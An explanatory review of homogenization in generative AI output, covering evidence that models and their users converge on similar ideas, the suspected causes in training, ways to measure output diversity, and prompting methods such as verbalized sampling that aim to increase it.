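# Reducing sameness in generative AI output: the methods and the evidence that they work

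## What homogenization is and where it comes from

Homogenization is a fall in the variety of a set of outputs, compared with a stated baseline such as work by people without AI. Generative AI models give many people similar answers, and the work people make with their help tends to converge. Giving a model the same prompt many times is the simplest way to see this. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, sent each of five near-identical requests, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", 1,000 times to each of four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, with no further instructions. Of the 20,000 stories, 51% contained a lighthouse and 26.5% a character named Elias. More than half of the stories from Anthropic's Claude had the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". The name Elias was about 900 times as common in these stories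 as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels.

Any one of the stories may be good, but a reader who sees only one cannot notice how similar they are, because variety is a property of the whole set.

### How a model picks its words

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) describes the possible texts as a tree. The prompt is the root, each possible next token starts a branch, and the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities along its path. Suppose a model gives "Elias" a probability of 0.6 as the hero's name, and "lighthouse" a probability of 0.7 as the setting once the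 hero is Elias. About 42 stories in 100 (0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42) will then put Elias in a lighthouse, and all other combinations will make up the remaining 58. The random draw works as intended, but the distribution it draws from is narrow. When a model keeps giving the same few answers where many others would be equally good, researchers call it mode collapse, after the mode, the statistical term for the most frequent value.

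The probabilities come from training. Developers first train a base model, which learns only to predict text. Given "Name a tree", it may well continue with another quiz question. Developers then turn the base model into a useful assistant through post-training, using example answers, rewards, or preference data (records of which of two or more answers people liked better). Nearly everyone who uses a chatbot uses a post-trained model.

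Rare answers still have some probability, so repeated sampling can produce them, but how much this helps in practice is disputed. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) concludes from about 1.1 million poems by 16 models that models with repetitive habits can still produce novel poems, and that they come close to human variety when the prompt is unusual. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) reports less encouraging results on problems with many correct solutions that a computer can check. When asked to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was correct every time, but eight correct answers contained on average only 1.16 different colourings. In tests with up to 512 draws per problem, the number of distinct solutions levelled off far below the number available. Repeated sampling is therefore a poor remedy by itself,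 even when the model's distribution contains more variety.

Researchers compare the meanings of texts using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, with a score of 1 when the directions are identical. Two stories about lonely old men by the sea can score high even if they share almost no nouns.

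### Three kinds of sameness

In the lighthouse stories, one model repeats itself. Different models also resemble each other. For *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name a tree in one word, eight times each, and 95% of the answers were "oak". When American students did a similar exercise around 2004, 31% gave oak first. The procedures differed and the students were a narrow group, but the models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of 20 categories. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) reports that stories by the same model are the most alike, that stories by different models are also alike, and that human stories vary the most.

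A model can repeat itself and still differ from other models. When Parikh asked Claude Fable 5 to name a cheese, it answered gouda in all eight runs, while the usual answer across models is cheddar.

The remaining kind is convergence in the work of people who use AI. In a brainstorming study at the Wharton School, participants invented a toy using a brick and a fan. The Mack Institute, the Wharton institute where two of the researchers work, reports in its summary *New in Nature* that 94% of the ideas from ChatGPT users shared overlapping concepts. Nine of those users separately named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle", according to Axios' *Study* (2025). In the group without AI, every idea was unique. Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, told the school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, that the overlap is unsurprising because the same prompt in many sessions draws on one underlying distribution.

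Stopping a model from repeating itself within a conversation does not necessarily stop its users from converging on the same ideas. Suppose a model asked for five toy ideas gives five quite different ones, but gives the same five to everybody. Thirty users then have five ideas between them, when they might have had 150, though none has reason to complain because each sees a varied list.

In *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, 2024), participants listed ideas for improving toys and for the consequences of impossible events. They used ChatGPT half the time and Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with cryptic advice such as "Turn it upside down", the other half. Each person's own ideas were about as varied with ChatGPT as with the cards, and by one count they covered 27% more categories. But different people's ideas were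 more alike with ChatGPT. Their average distance from the centre of the whole group's ideas was 0.24, compared with 0.28 with the cards. The analysis covered only 33 people and the group difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.038), so the size of the gap is uncertain. A plausible explanation is that people can see their own list and keep going until it looks varied, but they cannot see anyone else's.

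The reverse also happens, when a model stays repetitive but its users' ideas stay varied. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026), native and non-native English speakers wrote metaphors. Some worked without AI, some received AI ideas, and some thought of their own metaphor and used AI only to help explain it. Among native speakers, a metaphor's average similarity to the rest of the pool was 0.421 without AI, 0.457 with AI ideas and 0.426 with AI help on the explanation only. When the researchers had three models imitate the whole set of writers, using each writer's real background, every simulated pool was less varied than every human one. However, once the comparison included the explanations, the texts written with AI help on the explanation had also become more alike.

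The split between ideas and wording also appears outside the laboratory. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared personal statements by 372,793 college applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release in 2022. The variety of wording (lexical diversity) rose, while the variety of meaning (semantic diversity) fell. A comparison over time cannot show which applicants used AI, but it does show that counting different words could have missed the fall in variety of meaning.

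### The short-story experiment

Doshi and Hauser (2024) ran an early controlled test of convergence among users, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They asked 293 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence story about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet, and randomly assigned them to three groups. The first group wrote alone, the second could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and the third could request up to five. Writers could not paste in the AI's text or change the prompt that generated the ideas. Another 600 people rated the stories, at first without knowing that some writers had help from AI.

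Access to one idea raised the stories' novelty ratings by 5.4%, and access to five raised them by 8.1%. Ratings for usefulness, meaning that a story suited its readers and might become a publishable book, rose by 3.7% and 9.0%. Most of the gain went to people who had scored low on a short creativity test beforehand. With up to five ideas available, their stories were rated as much as 26.6% better written, while high scorers gained little.

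Doshi and Hauser measured the cosine similarity between each story's embedding and the average embedding of all the other stories in its group, then multiplied it by 100. Stories in the one-idea group scored 0.87 points higher than those by unaided writers, and stories in the five-idea group scored 0.72 points higher. The unaided stories' scores spanned only 8.1 points, so the increases equal 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. Most of the convergence remained when writers were offered five ideas instead of one. Stories written with AI help were also about 5% closer to GPT-4's ideas, which suggests that writers anchored on what they had read.

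Doshi and Hauser liken the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI help but the range of stories shrinks if all of them use it. Their study design cannot show how far this applies to longer work, later models, or writers who can word their own prompts.

### How large the effect is

De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies of co-creation, where a person and a model both contribute to the final product. Their conference paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an overall effect of d = 0.334. They found no sign that publication bias explained this effect.

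The statistic d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread within a group. A value of 0.334 means that work made with AI is, on average, about a third of a standard deviation more similar than work made without it. It does not mean that a third of the variety has gone. If the similarity scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, about 63% of the AI-assisted works are more similar to their peers than the average unassisted work is, compared with 50% if AI had no effect. The two curves overlap by about 87%. Nobody could spot this effect by comparing a few pairs of stories, and the argument for caring about it depends on how many people use the same few systems.

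The effect also varies by task. Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that it was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and weaker in very open exercises, such as listing uses for a paperclip. One likely reason is that people rely more on the model's suggestions when the task calls for a specific solution. The analysis found no clear differences between the open exercises, writing and visual art. Studies comparing essays and artworks published before and after the tools spread also showed a small effect. In a few experiments, the sameness persisted when people moved on to new tasks without AI, though de Rooij and Biskjaer call that evidence preliminary. Nearly all the studies concern text tools.

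### Suspected causes, and what acts on them

Training data is an obvious possible cause of homogenization because it over-represents some people, places and plots. Rios-Sialer adds that models tend to amplify common patterns and lose rare ones. Parikh's tests of base models partly fit this. The models already ranked the answer that most chatbots give above its rivals in 56–68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. But word frequency is a poor explanation. "Potato" is more common in English text than "carrot", yet when Parikh asked for a vegetable, 92% of the answers were carrot and 4 out of 828 were potato.

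Post-training probably contributes more to homogenization, and *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) attributes low variety largely to it. Raters may prefer familiar text, in which case preference data trains the model to write typical text. Small amounts of post-training data can have a large effect. Hamilton and Mimno searched the public training data of OLMo 3, the Allen Institute's model, for the eleven words most characteristic of the lighthouse stories. Fewer than 4% of the stories in its post-training data contained any of these words, and the share was higher in the preference data than in the example answers.

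The training objective may also cause homogenization separately. Suppose a prompt has two good answers, A and B, which earn rewards r_A and r_B, and the model gives A with probability p. Its expected reward is p·r_A + (1 − p)·r_B. If A earns even slightly more, the best policy is to give A every time. If the two earn the same, every value of p scores equally well, so the model can stop giving B without losing any reward. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the base model, which reduces this effect, but earlier work that Parikh cites found that under common settings the optimal output distribution still has a single peak.

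Chat formatting may also contribute. Assistant software wraps each request in fixed markers, and these alone may trigger a narrow assistant style. There is less evidence for this explanation, and Rios-Sialer's review attributes the sameness to the content of post-training data, not its format. Users can also contribute by sending the same prompts. In the study by Anderson and colleagues, 31 of 36 participants pasted the task's wording straight into ChatGPT, and in Doshi and Hauser's experiment every writer on a given topic sent the same prompt by design.

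The causes a person can address depend on what they control. Anyone with a chat window can ask for several answers at once, which works around the pull toward the single typical answer, or vary the prompt between requests, which addresses the sameness caused by identical prompts. Someone with access to the model's settings can flatten the narrow distribution that training produced, and someone with access to several models can combine them, which helps to the extent that their training differed. Changing the preference data or the objective requires retraining, which takes access to the model's weights and a lot of money. When people converge because they take their ideas from the same source, dividing the work differently or rewarding originality can help even if the model stays the same. Any of these methods can appear to work when it has only varied the wording, as the college essays show,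 so measurement has to come first.

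## Measuring sameness and testing whether it fell

Testing whether a new prompt or a retrained model gives more varied answers requires deciding which differences count, how to score them and what to compare the score with. Each choice can change the conclusion.

### Deciding what should vary

A model that solves the same equation five times should get the same result, though five different methods might help a student. Five stories should differ in plot or setting, not just in the hero's name. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) sorted requests into eight categories by the kind of difference a user would care about. They wrote prompts that ask for that kind of difference and tested them on 300 requests. The table gives the average number of meaningfully different answers, out of five, from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

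| Task | Example | What should vary | Same prompt five times | General request for different answers | Task-specific request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | Nothing | 2.03 | 2.21 | 1.04 |
| Many correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country | The answer | 1.60 | 4.79 | 4.91 |
| Random choice | Roll a make-believe die | The option | 3.09 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
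| Problem with one solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | The method | 1.16 | 1.34 | 2.47 |
| Open problem or design | Design a comfortable room that uses little energy | The approach | no data | no data | no data |
| Encyclopedia question | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | The factual perspective | 1.16 | 2.63 | 3.47 |
| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle | Plot, genre, tone and similar elements | 1.52 | 2.73 | 3.92 |
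| Advice or opinion | What is a good Mother's Day gift? | The viewpoint | 1.14 | 3.52 | 4.12 |

In the task-specific method, a model first assigns the request to a category, and software then adds that category's instruction to the prompt. For creative writing, the instruction is to give five responses that differ in tone, genre, point of view, theme or structure. For a maths problem, it is that there is one correct answer and each response should use a different strategy. The last two columns come from prompts that request all five answers in a single reply. Jain and colleagues also tried requesting one new answer at a time, with the earlier ones still visible. This worked less well for GPT-4o, but it gave the best result for Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet on creative writing, at 4.20 kinds out of five.

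Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of each next word more random, had much less effect. Moving from the lowest setting to the highest increased the number of kinds of creative answer GPT-4o gave from 1.20 to 1.58.

On questions with one correct answer, GPT-4o gave about two different answers whether it received the same prompt five times or a general request for variety, so some had to be wrong. When the task-specific prompt instructed it to keep its answer the same, it nearly always did, though a repeated answer can still be wrong. On a set of hard factual questions, GPT-4o was right 42% of the time with the task-specific prompt, 37% with plain repetition and 31% with the general request, but each figure has a standard error of six or seven percentage points.

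Jain and colleagues had a model grade each answer from 1 to 5 against a checklist written for that request, and they conclude that the extra variety barely lowers quality. But GPT-4o's advice scored 4.76 with plain repetition and 4.05 with the task-specific prompt, and its encyclopedia answers fell from 4.73 to 3.61. Much of this loss also appears with the general request (4.17 for advice and 3.91 for encyclopedia answers), so it probably comes from putting five answers in one reply. Jain and colleagues capped every reply at the same length, which left each of the five answers about a fifth of the space.

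The variety scores also need some caution because the models that judged whether two stories differed received nearly the same list of elements (tone, genre, point of view, theme, structure) that the prompt had asked the writer to vary. A method will look good on a test that matches its instructions so closely. The test also measures only the variety that one user sees, not whether different users get the same answers.

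A single request can also call for sameness in one respect and variety in another. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) gives the example of a patient who asks how to manage severe chronic pain. The facts about drug interactions and warnings about doses should stay the same in every reply, while the treatments suggested should cover a wide range. A single variety score for the whole reply would combine variation in the facts and warnings with variation in the treatments.

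### Scoring the variety

Suppose you ask a model five times to name a story's hero. In one test it answers Elias four times and Mara once, and in another Elias three times and Mara twice. The simplest measure, the number of distinct answers, is 2 in both tests because it doesn't reflect how evenly the answers are split between the names.

The chance that two randomly drawn answers differ does take this into account. If pᵢ is the share of answers of kind i, then

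chance of a difference = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

For the 4–1 split this is 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.32, and for the 3–2 split it is 1 − (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.48. These figures assume drawing with replacement, so an answer can be paired with itself. Comparing only separate answers gives 0.40 and 0.60, because 4 and 6 of the 10 possible pairs differ. The gap shrinks as the sample grows, but with five answers it is large enough to distort a comparison between studies that used different versions of the measure.

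Many people find an effective number of kinds easier to interpret:

effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The effective number is the number of equally common kinds that would give the same spread. A 4–1 split has an effective number of about 1.65, and a 3–2 split has one of about 1.96, close to the 2 for an even split.

Stories and essays rarely fall into such neat kinds, so researchers usually start from embeddings and average over all pairs. For n texts with embeddings x₁ to xₙ,

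mean pairwise distance = 1 − the average of cos(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs

The Vendi score applies the idea of an effective number to the same similarities. It starts from a table K with the similarity of every text to every other text, and 1 on the diagonal. Dividing K by n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λᵢ (numbers that summarize its structure) add up to 1 and play the part of the shares pᵢ:

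Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

If texts of the same kind have similarity 1 and texts of different kinds have similarity 0, the non-zero eigenvalues are the shares, and the Vendi scores of the two sets of names are again 1.65 and 1.96. The score runs from 1, when all texts are identical, to n. *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025) explains that a set with a score of v is as diverse as v completely dissimilar items. *The Vendi Score* (2022) notes that the score doubles when the number of equally common, unrelated kinds doubles, so ratios and percentages make sense. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family of measures that give more or less weight to rare kinds.

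The Vendi score can distinguish between sets of texts that have the same average distance. For example, a set of ten texts could contain five copies each of two unrelated stories. Of the 45 pairs, 25 have distance 1 and 20 have distance 0, so the mean is 0.56. A second set could contain ten different stories, with a distance of 0.56 between every pair. The Vendi score is 2 for the first set and 6 for the second.

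*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 21 measures could rank datasets correctly by variety (how many kinds there are), balance (how evenly the items spread over them) and disparity (how far apart the kinds are). For each property, Su and colleagues built series of five datasets, each with 10,000 items, in which only that property changed. On sentences from Wikipedia, the mean pairwise distance did about half as well as on simulated data, and they advise against using it. The best measure overall was graph entropy, which builds a network from the embeddings and scores its structure. Its average rank correlation with the true order was 0.88, against 0.77 for the best version of the Vendi score, their second choice.

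The ranking partly depended on the embedding model. Mean pairwise distance tracked balance well with one model and poorly with another. All the tests used very large sets of single sentences, so the ranking may not hold for 30 short stories. The older experiments on AI-assisted writing, including Doshi and Hauser's, relied on some form of average similarity. Their results still show that texts became more similar on average, but not whether whole kinds of story disappeared.

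### Scores that include quality

Unlike these measures, *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), a widely used test of variety, also assesses whether the answers are good. It contains 1,100 requests that different people would answer differently. Two answers count as the same kind if a user who has seen one would gain little from seeing the other, so a retelling with the same plot and new character names does not count as a new story. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule, trained a small language model on 1,000 of them to make the judgment, and used the other 100 to check it. The software compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches, and the score is the number of groups.

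When each of 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 answered the same prompt ten times, the ten answers often fell into only two or three kinds. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 kinds and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.76. Meta's very small Llama 3.2-1B had the highest average, 6.74. In Google's Gemma 2 family, the small 2B model averaged 5.66 and the 27B model 3.03.

Zhang and colleagues then scored the usefulness of the whole series. An answer that repeats an earlier kind earns nothing, and a new kind earns its quality score from 1 to 10. Later answers count for less, because the formula assumes that after each answer the user has an 80% chance (p = 0.8) of asking for another:

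utility = (1 − p)/(1 − pᵏ) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ × (quality of answer i if it is new, otherwise 0)

With ten answers (k = 10), the first carries 22% of the weight and the tenth 3%. A model that gave the same perfect answer ten times would score 2.24 out of 10. Llama 3.2-1B gave the most kinds of answer, but many of them were poor, so it scored 2.81, compared with 4.63 for Gemma 2-2B.

Zhang and colleagues also compared ways of prompting three larger models on 100 of the requests. Rewording the request or telling the model to be unique helped little. Keeping the earlier answers in the conversation and asking for a different one made all three models' answers about as varied as those of a group of eight people.

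Diversity coverage drops the assumption about the user's patience. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, introduced it for their work on choosing a model for each request. For a budget of B answers to an open question,

diversity coverage = total quality of the distinct answers ÷ (B × highest possible quality)

Suppose five answers fall into two kinds, with qualities of 8 and 6 out of 10. Coverage is then (8 + 6)/50, or 28%. When a question has a fixed list of correct answers and the model may give at least that many, coverage is the share of the list that the model found. Coverage doesn't depend on the order of the answers, so it suits someone who will read all of them, while NoveltyBench's formula better suits someone who may stop after two.

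### How the scores go wrong

A score can rise because of the wording alone, as with the college essays. Guo, Shang and Clavel (2025) avoid this by measuring vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning separately. Embeddings help, but style also affects them. In *Evidence Against LLM Homogenization in Creative Writing*, Ghods, Liu and colleagues describe a partial remedy from earlier research, in which a model reduces every text to its key points in the same voice before the embeddings are compared. The paper is a student class project, and they warn that its results are better evidence about faulty measures than about sameness.

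Text length also affects measures of vocabulary diversity. In *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025), the models' texts averaged 466 words and the human texts 273, and the models used 90% more different words per text. Counting different words within a moving window of fixed length reduced this lead to about 12%. Comparisons should therefore use texts of similar length or a measure that corrects for length. Different measures of vocabulary can also rank the same models differently. In *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), ChatGPT 5.1 used fewer one-off words than Google's Gemini 2.5 but spread its word use more evenly.

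Gibberish is a particular problem because random strings of words resemble nothing else and so score as highly diverse. None of the purely statistical measures can distinguish a strange idea from an incoherent sentence. Methods that make word choice more random could therefore score well by producing gibberish, since higher temperatures increase incoherence more than novelty, according to research that Rios-Sialer cites.

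Using a model to classify whether two answers share an idea avoids some of these errors but introduces others. NoveltyBench's classifier matched human labels on 79% of the 100 held-out pairs. When Liu and colleagues tested it on 100 pairs from another collection, it matched on 88%, but its F1 score, which penalizes both missed matches and false ones, was 0.735, down from 0.811 in the original test.

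A classifier that is 79% accurate on pairs can considerably distort a count of kinds. If it erred at random on 21% of comparisons, ten answers that all share one idea would count as about 2.1 kinds on average, and ten entirely different answers as about 5.4. Real errors cannot be this random, since one model scored 6.74, above that 5.4. But errors of this sort bring the scores of very repetitive and very varied models closer together, so a score of two kinds out of ten may come from a model whose ten answers all share one idea.

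The definition given to the judge can matter even more than the judge's accuracy. In *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments*, Byun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested weighted word overlap, embeddings and a judging model on biological hypotheses, each written as a chain of causes leading from a first event to an observed result. They made altered copies whose relation to the original they knew. All three methods correctly treated reworded copies as the same hypothesis. In other copies, the researchers replaced the first event, which by their definition makes a new hypothesis. Word overlap flagged none of these as different, embeddings flagged 8% and the judging model flagged 83%. Most of the text was unchanged, so overall similarity stayed high.

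Byun and colleagues then changed only the judge's instructions. It flagged 38% of these copies when given no criteria and 96% when told to check the chain step by step. Reversing the order of the two hypotheses changed 5.6% of its decisions. Researchers who report a model's verdicts should therefore publish the exact instructions and try more than one version before trusting a small difference. They should do the same for the cut-off at which a classifier calls two answers equivalent, which users can adjust in Inspect Evals' *NoveltyBench*, a ready-made version of the test.

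Human ratings are the best check on automatic scores, though they are slow and expensive. Jain and colleagues asked 11 people whether the answers in each of 105 pairs were meaningfully different, without showing them the eight categories, and compared the majority view with the automatic scores. Judging models that were given the category came closest, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.94. The correlation was 0.78 for embeddings, 0.63 for vocabulary and 0.60 for the NoveltyBench classifier. The raters' labels matched 99% of the time for questions with one correct answer but only 74% for creative writing, the lowest of any category, and no automatic score can be expected to settle cases that divide the raters.

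### Choosing a baseline

A fall in sameness has to be measured against a baseline. Comparing a model with people shows whether it covers the range of human answers, but the people sampled have to suit the question. NoveltyBench's human answers came from eight of its authors, who all worked or studied at the same university, so Zhang and colleagues treat them as a lower limit on human variety. When asked for the best car to buy in 2023, the eight named eight different cars, while five sample answers from GPT-4o all named the same Toyota. One person asked repeatedly would probably name the same car each time too, so the fair comparison is between many answers from a model and one answer each from many people.

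The natural baseline for measuring the effect of post-training is the same model before that training. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) conclude in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* that alignment, meaning training toward human preferences, reduces the variety of a model's concepts. A third possible baseline is the source data. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran compare a model's output with the training data available for the task, and describe models that write only positive reviews of books with a mixed reception. A model could match its source data perfectly and still show less variety than people do, if the data also had less.

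These baselines also make it possible to say when there is too much variety. Researchers call this over-dispersion, the opposite error to mode collapse. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, define both through the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt coincide:

C = Σ pᵢ²  and  R = C(model) ÷ C(target)

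A ratio R above 1 means mode collapse and a ratio below 1 means over-dispersion. If R is 2, the model offers half as many effective choices as the target. In the American student exercise from the previous section, 31% named oak when asked for a tree, so two students picked at random would name the same tree at least 9.6% of the time (0.31²). Two answers from a model that named 20 trees equally often would match only 5% of the time, so R would be at most 0.52. The model would be more varied than the students but would misrepresent them badly.

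Both errors occur in practice. Skobelev and colleagues compared the answers of four small open models with people's answers in three large surveys, and three of the models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. They also compared the models with human solutions to programming problems, scoring the similarity of program structures instead of exact matches. The four models' ratios there ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some were too uniform and others too varied on the same task.

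A ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee that the model's answers match people's. If 80% of people answer yes to a yes-or-no question and 80% of the model's answers are no, the two collision probabilities are identical. Anyone using a model to stand in for a population needs to check which answers are common as well as how concentrated they are. A novelist looking for ideas, however, may welcome more variety than people produce, as long as the ideas are usable.

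### Making the comparison fair

The methods being compared should produce the same number of answers, because larger samples contain more kinds of answer. If a model has ten equally likely answers, five draws will contain about 4.1 different answers on average, and 20 draws about 8.8. When the sample sizes already differ, the analyst can draw many random samples from the larger set, each the size of the smaller one, and average their scores. Answers that fail a quality check should still count toward the total. Otherwise a method that needs 50 attempts to get ten usable ideas will look as efficient as one that needs ten.

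Testing whether a change to a system altered its output requires controlling for ordinary variation between runs. Byun and colleagues measured how much self-criticism changed a system's hypotheses, and they also reran identical settings. With one round of criticism, two runs of the same settings disagreed on 58% to 76% of the hypotheses, so without the reruns almost any change to the system would have seemed to have a large effect. They subtracted the average disagreement between identical runs from the disagreement between different settings. By this measure, adding the first round of criticism accounted for 34.5 percentage points of extra disagreement, and going from one round to five added only 1.3.

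Quality needs its own score, because a score that combines it with variety can stay flat while variety rises and quality falls. The result also depends on how quality is measured. When Jain and colleagues used a reward model, a model trained to predict which answers people prefer, the task-specific prompts appeared to lower quality much more than they did on the checklists. GPT-4o's advice dropped from 1.13 to −0.74 on the reward model's scale. If people tend to prefer familiar text, as some explanations of mode collapse suppose, a reward model may give unusual answers lower scores simply because they are unusual. Human raters who do not know which method produced each answer are a useful second check, and they should judge quality separately from difference.

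### Why 44,850 pairs are only 300 observations

Comparing every text in a set of 300 with every other gives 300 × 299/2 = 44,850 pairs. Each text appears in 299 of those pairs, so one very odd story would increase 299 distances at once. A standard statistical test that treats each pair as an independent observation therefore makes almost any difference look significant. The study has only 300 independent observations, or fewer if some people wrote several texts.

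Treating each pair of texts as an independent observation can understate the standard error of the average distance among n texts by a factor of up to √(n − 1), which is about 17 for 300 texts. How close a study comes to that limit depends on how much individual texts differ in their typical distance from the rest. Giving each text a single score, such as its similarity to the average of the others, reduces the number of observations to 300, though the scores still depend on each other slightly because those averages are calculated from mostly the same texts.

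Resampling whole texts solves most of the problem. The analyst draws 300 texts at random from the original 300, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst then recalculates the average distance, leaving out pairs of copies of the same text, because their zero distances would make the set look too uniform. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives an approximate 95% confidence interval. To compare two methods, the analyst resamples each method's texts separately and records the difference in average distance each time.

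If each person wrote several texts, the resampling should draw people and include everything each person wrote, because one person's stories tend to resemble each other. When the same people worked with and without AI, as in the experiment by Anderson and colleagues, each person's work from both conditions should stay together. Tests of models should treat prompts the same way. A thousand answers to one request give a precise estimate for that request but very little information about others, so a claim about a model in general requires many requests, and the resampling should draw requests as well as answers.

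## Asking the model for several answers at once

Anyone with a chat window can ask for five jokes instead of one. When a model writes several jokes in one reply, the earlier ones are part of the text it is continuing, so it can avoid repeating them. Separate requests give it no such chance. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, made five separate requests for a joke about cars and got the same joke every time: the car had a flat tyre because it ran over a fork in the road. A single request for five jokes with their probabilities produced five different ones, among them a sheep that drives a Lamb-orghini. (This is not the team behind NoveltyBench, which another Zhang led.)

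### Three ways to ask

A prompt can ask for one answer ("Tell me a joke about coffee"), a list of answers ("Tell me five jokes about coffee"), or a list in which the model also states how likely each answer is ("Tell me five jokes about coffee with their probabilities"). Zhang and colleagues call the third kind verbalized sampling, because the model writes out a distribution of answers instead of leaving the software to draw one.

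Their ready-made prompt is a standing instruction placed before the user's message. It instructs the model to give five possible responses to every query, each with a text and a numeric probability, and to sample them at random. The user then types an ordinary request, such as one for a short story about a bear. The sampling instruction has two versions, one for responses from the full distribution and one for responses from its tails, each with a probability below 0.10.

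In tests on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, poems, stories and jokes became more varied as Zhang and colleagues lowered that threshold. Five answers that each have a probability below 0.10 together account for less than half of the distribution, so this version deliberately leaves out the most common answers. It suits a search for unusual ideas, but it would be a poor way to estimate what a population would say, because a survey mostly needs to capture the common answers.

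Longer lists gave more variety, but quality fell when they became too long, so Zhang and colleagues requested five poems or stories at a time, and 20 answers to short questions such as "Name a US state". To collect 30 stories, they sent the five-story request six times.

Liu and colleagues collected 50 answers to each of a set of real user requests in three ways: one answer per reply, two per reply, or as many as the model could think of. For a model picked at random from their 18, the 50 answers included an average of 13.7 different ones with single requests, 18.3 with pairs and 27.8 with full lists. Average quality fell from 4.9 to 4.5 to 3.7 out of 10. The answers also got shorter, by about two-thirds on another set of questions, and those late in a list were worse and more uneven than those near the top. Diversity coverage, which counts both variety and quality, still nearly doubled,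 from 9.9% to 18.1%. A list is therefore better for people who will sort through many answers, but not for those who need only one good answer.

Zhang and colleagues also tested two extensions of verbalized sampling. In the step-by-step variant, the model reasons about the task before it writes its list. In the multi-turn variant, the model writes five answers with probabilities, and the user then asks for five more in the same conversation so that the model can avoid repeating its earlier answers.

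### Why training might favour the typical answer

The case for verbalized sampling starts with the people who rate answers for preference data. Psychologists have found that people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters do the same, a model trained on their choices earns a bonus for typical text whether or not that text is better. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias. They measure how typical an answer y to a prompt x is by its log-probability under the base model, and write the reward as

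reward(x, y) = true quality(x, y) + α × log P_base(y | x)

where α is the strength of the bias. Post-training looks for the model that earns the highest average reward, minus a penalty of β times its distance from the base model. The solution to that problem is well known: multiply each answer's base probability by exp(reward/β), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. With the reward above, the bias term becomes P_base raised to the power α/β, which gives

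P_trained(y | x) ∝ P_base(y | x)^γ × exp(true quality(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose two jokes are equally good, and the base model tells the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. The quality factor is the same for both, so it cancels. Without any bias, γ is 1 and the trained model keeps the 60–40 split. If α is four times β, γ is 5. Then 0.6⁵ is about 0.078 and 0.4⁵ is about 0.010, and after rescaling these to sum to 1, the first joke appears about 88% of the time. At γ = 10, the split is 98–2. A small preference for the familiar can nearly eliminate an equally good answer. Where one answer is clearly better than the others, the quality factor matters more and the bias matters less.

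To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 with the Llama 3.1 405B base model and 0.65 with the GLM 4.5 base model, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other had 42–47% higher odds of being rated more helpful.

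These estimates cannot go straight into the formula for γ, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while the test used the average per token. For answers of 100 tokens, the total is 100 times the average, so a coefficient of 0.57 on the average corresponds to 0.0057 on the total. If β were 0.1, γ would be about 1.06, not the 6.7 that direct substitution suggests. The test supports the direction of the effect but provides little evidence about its size.

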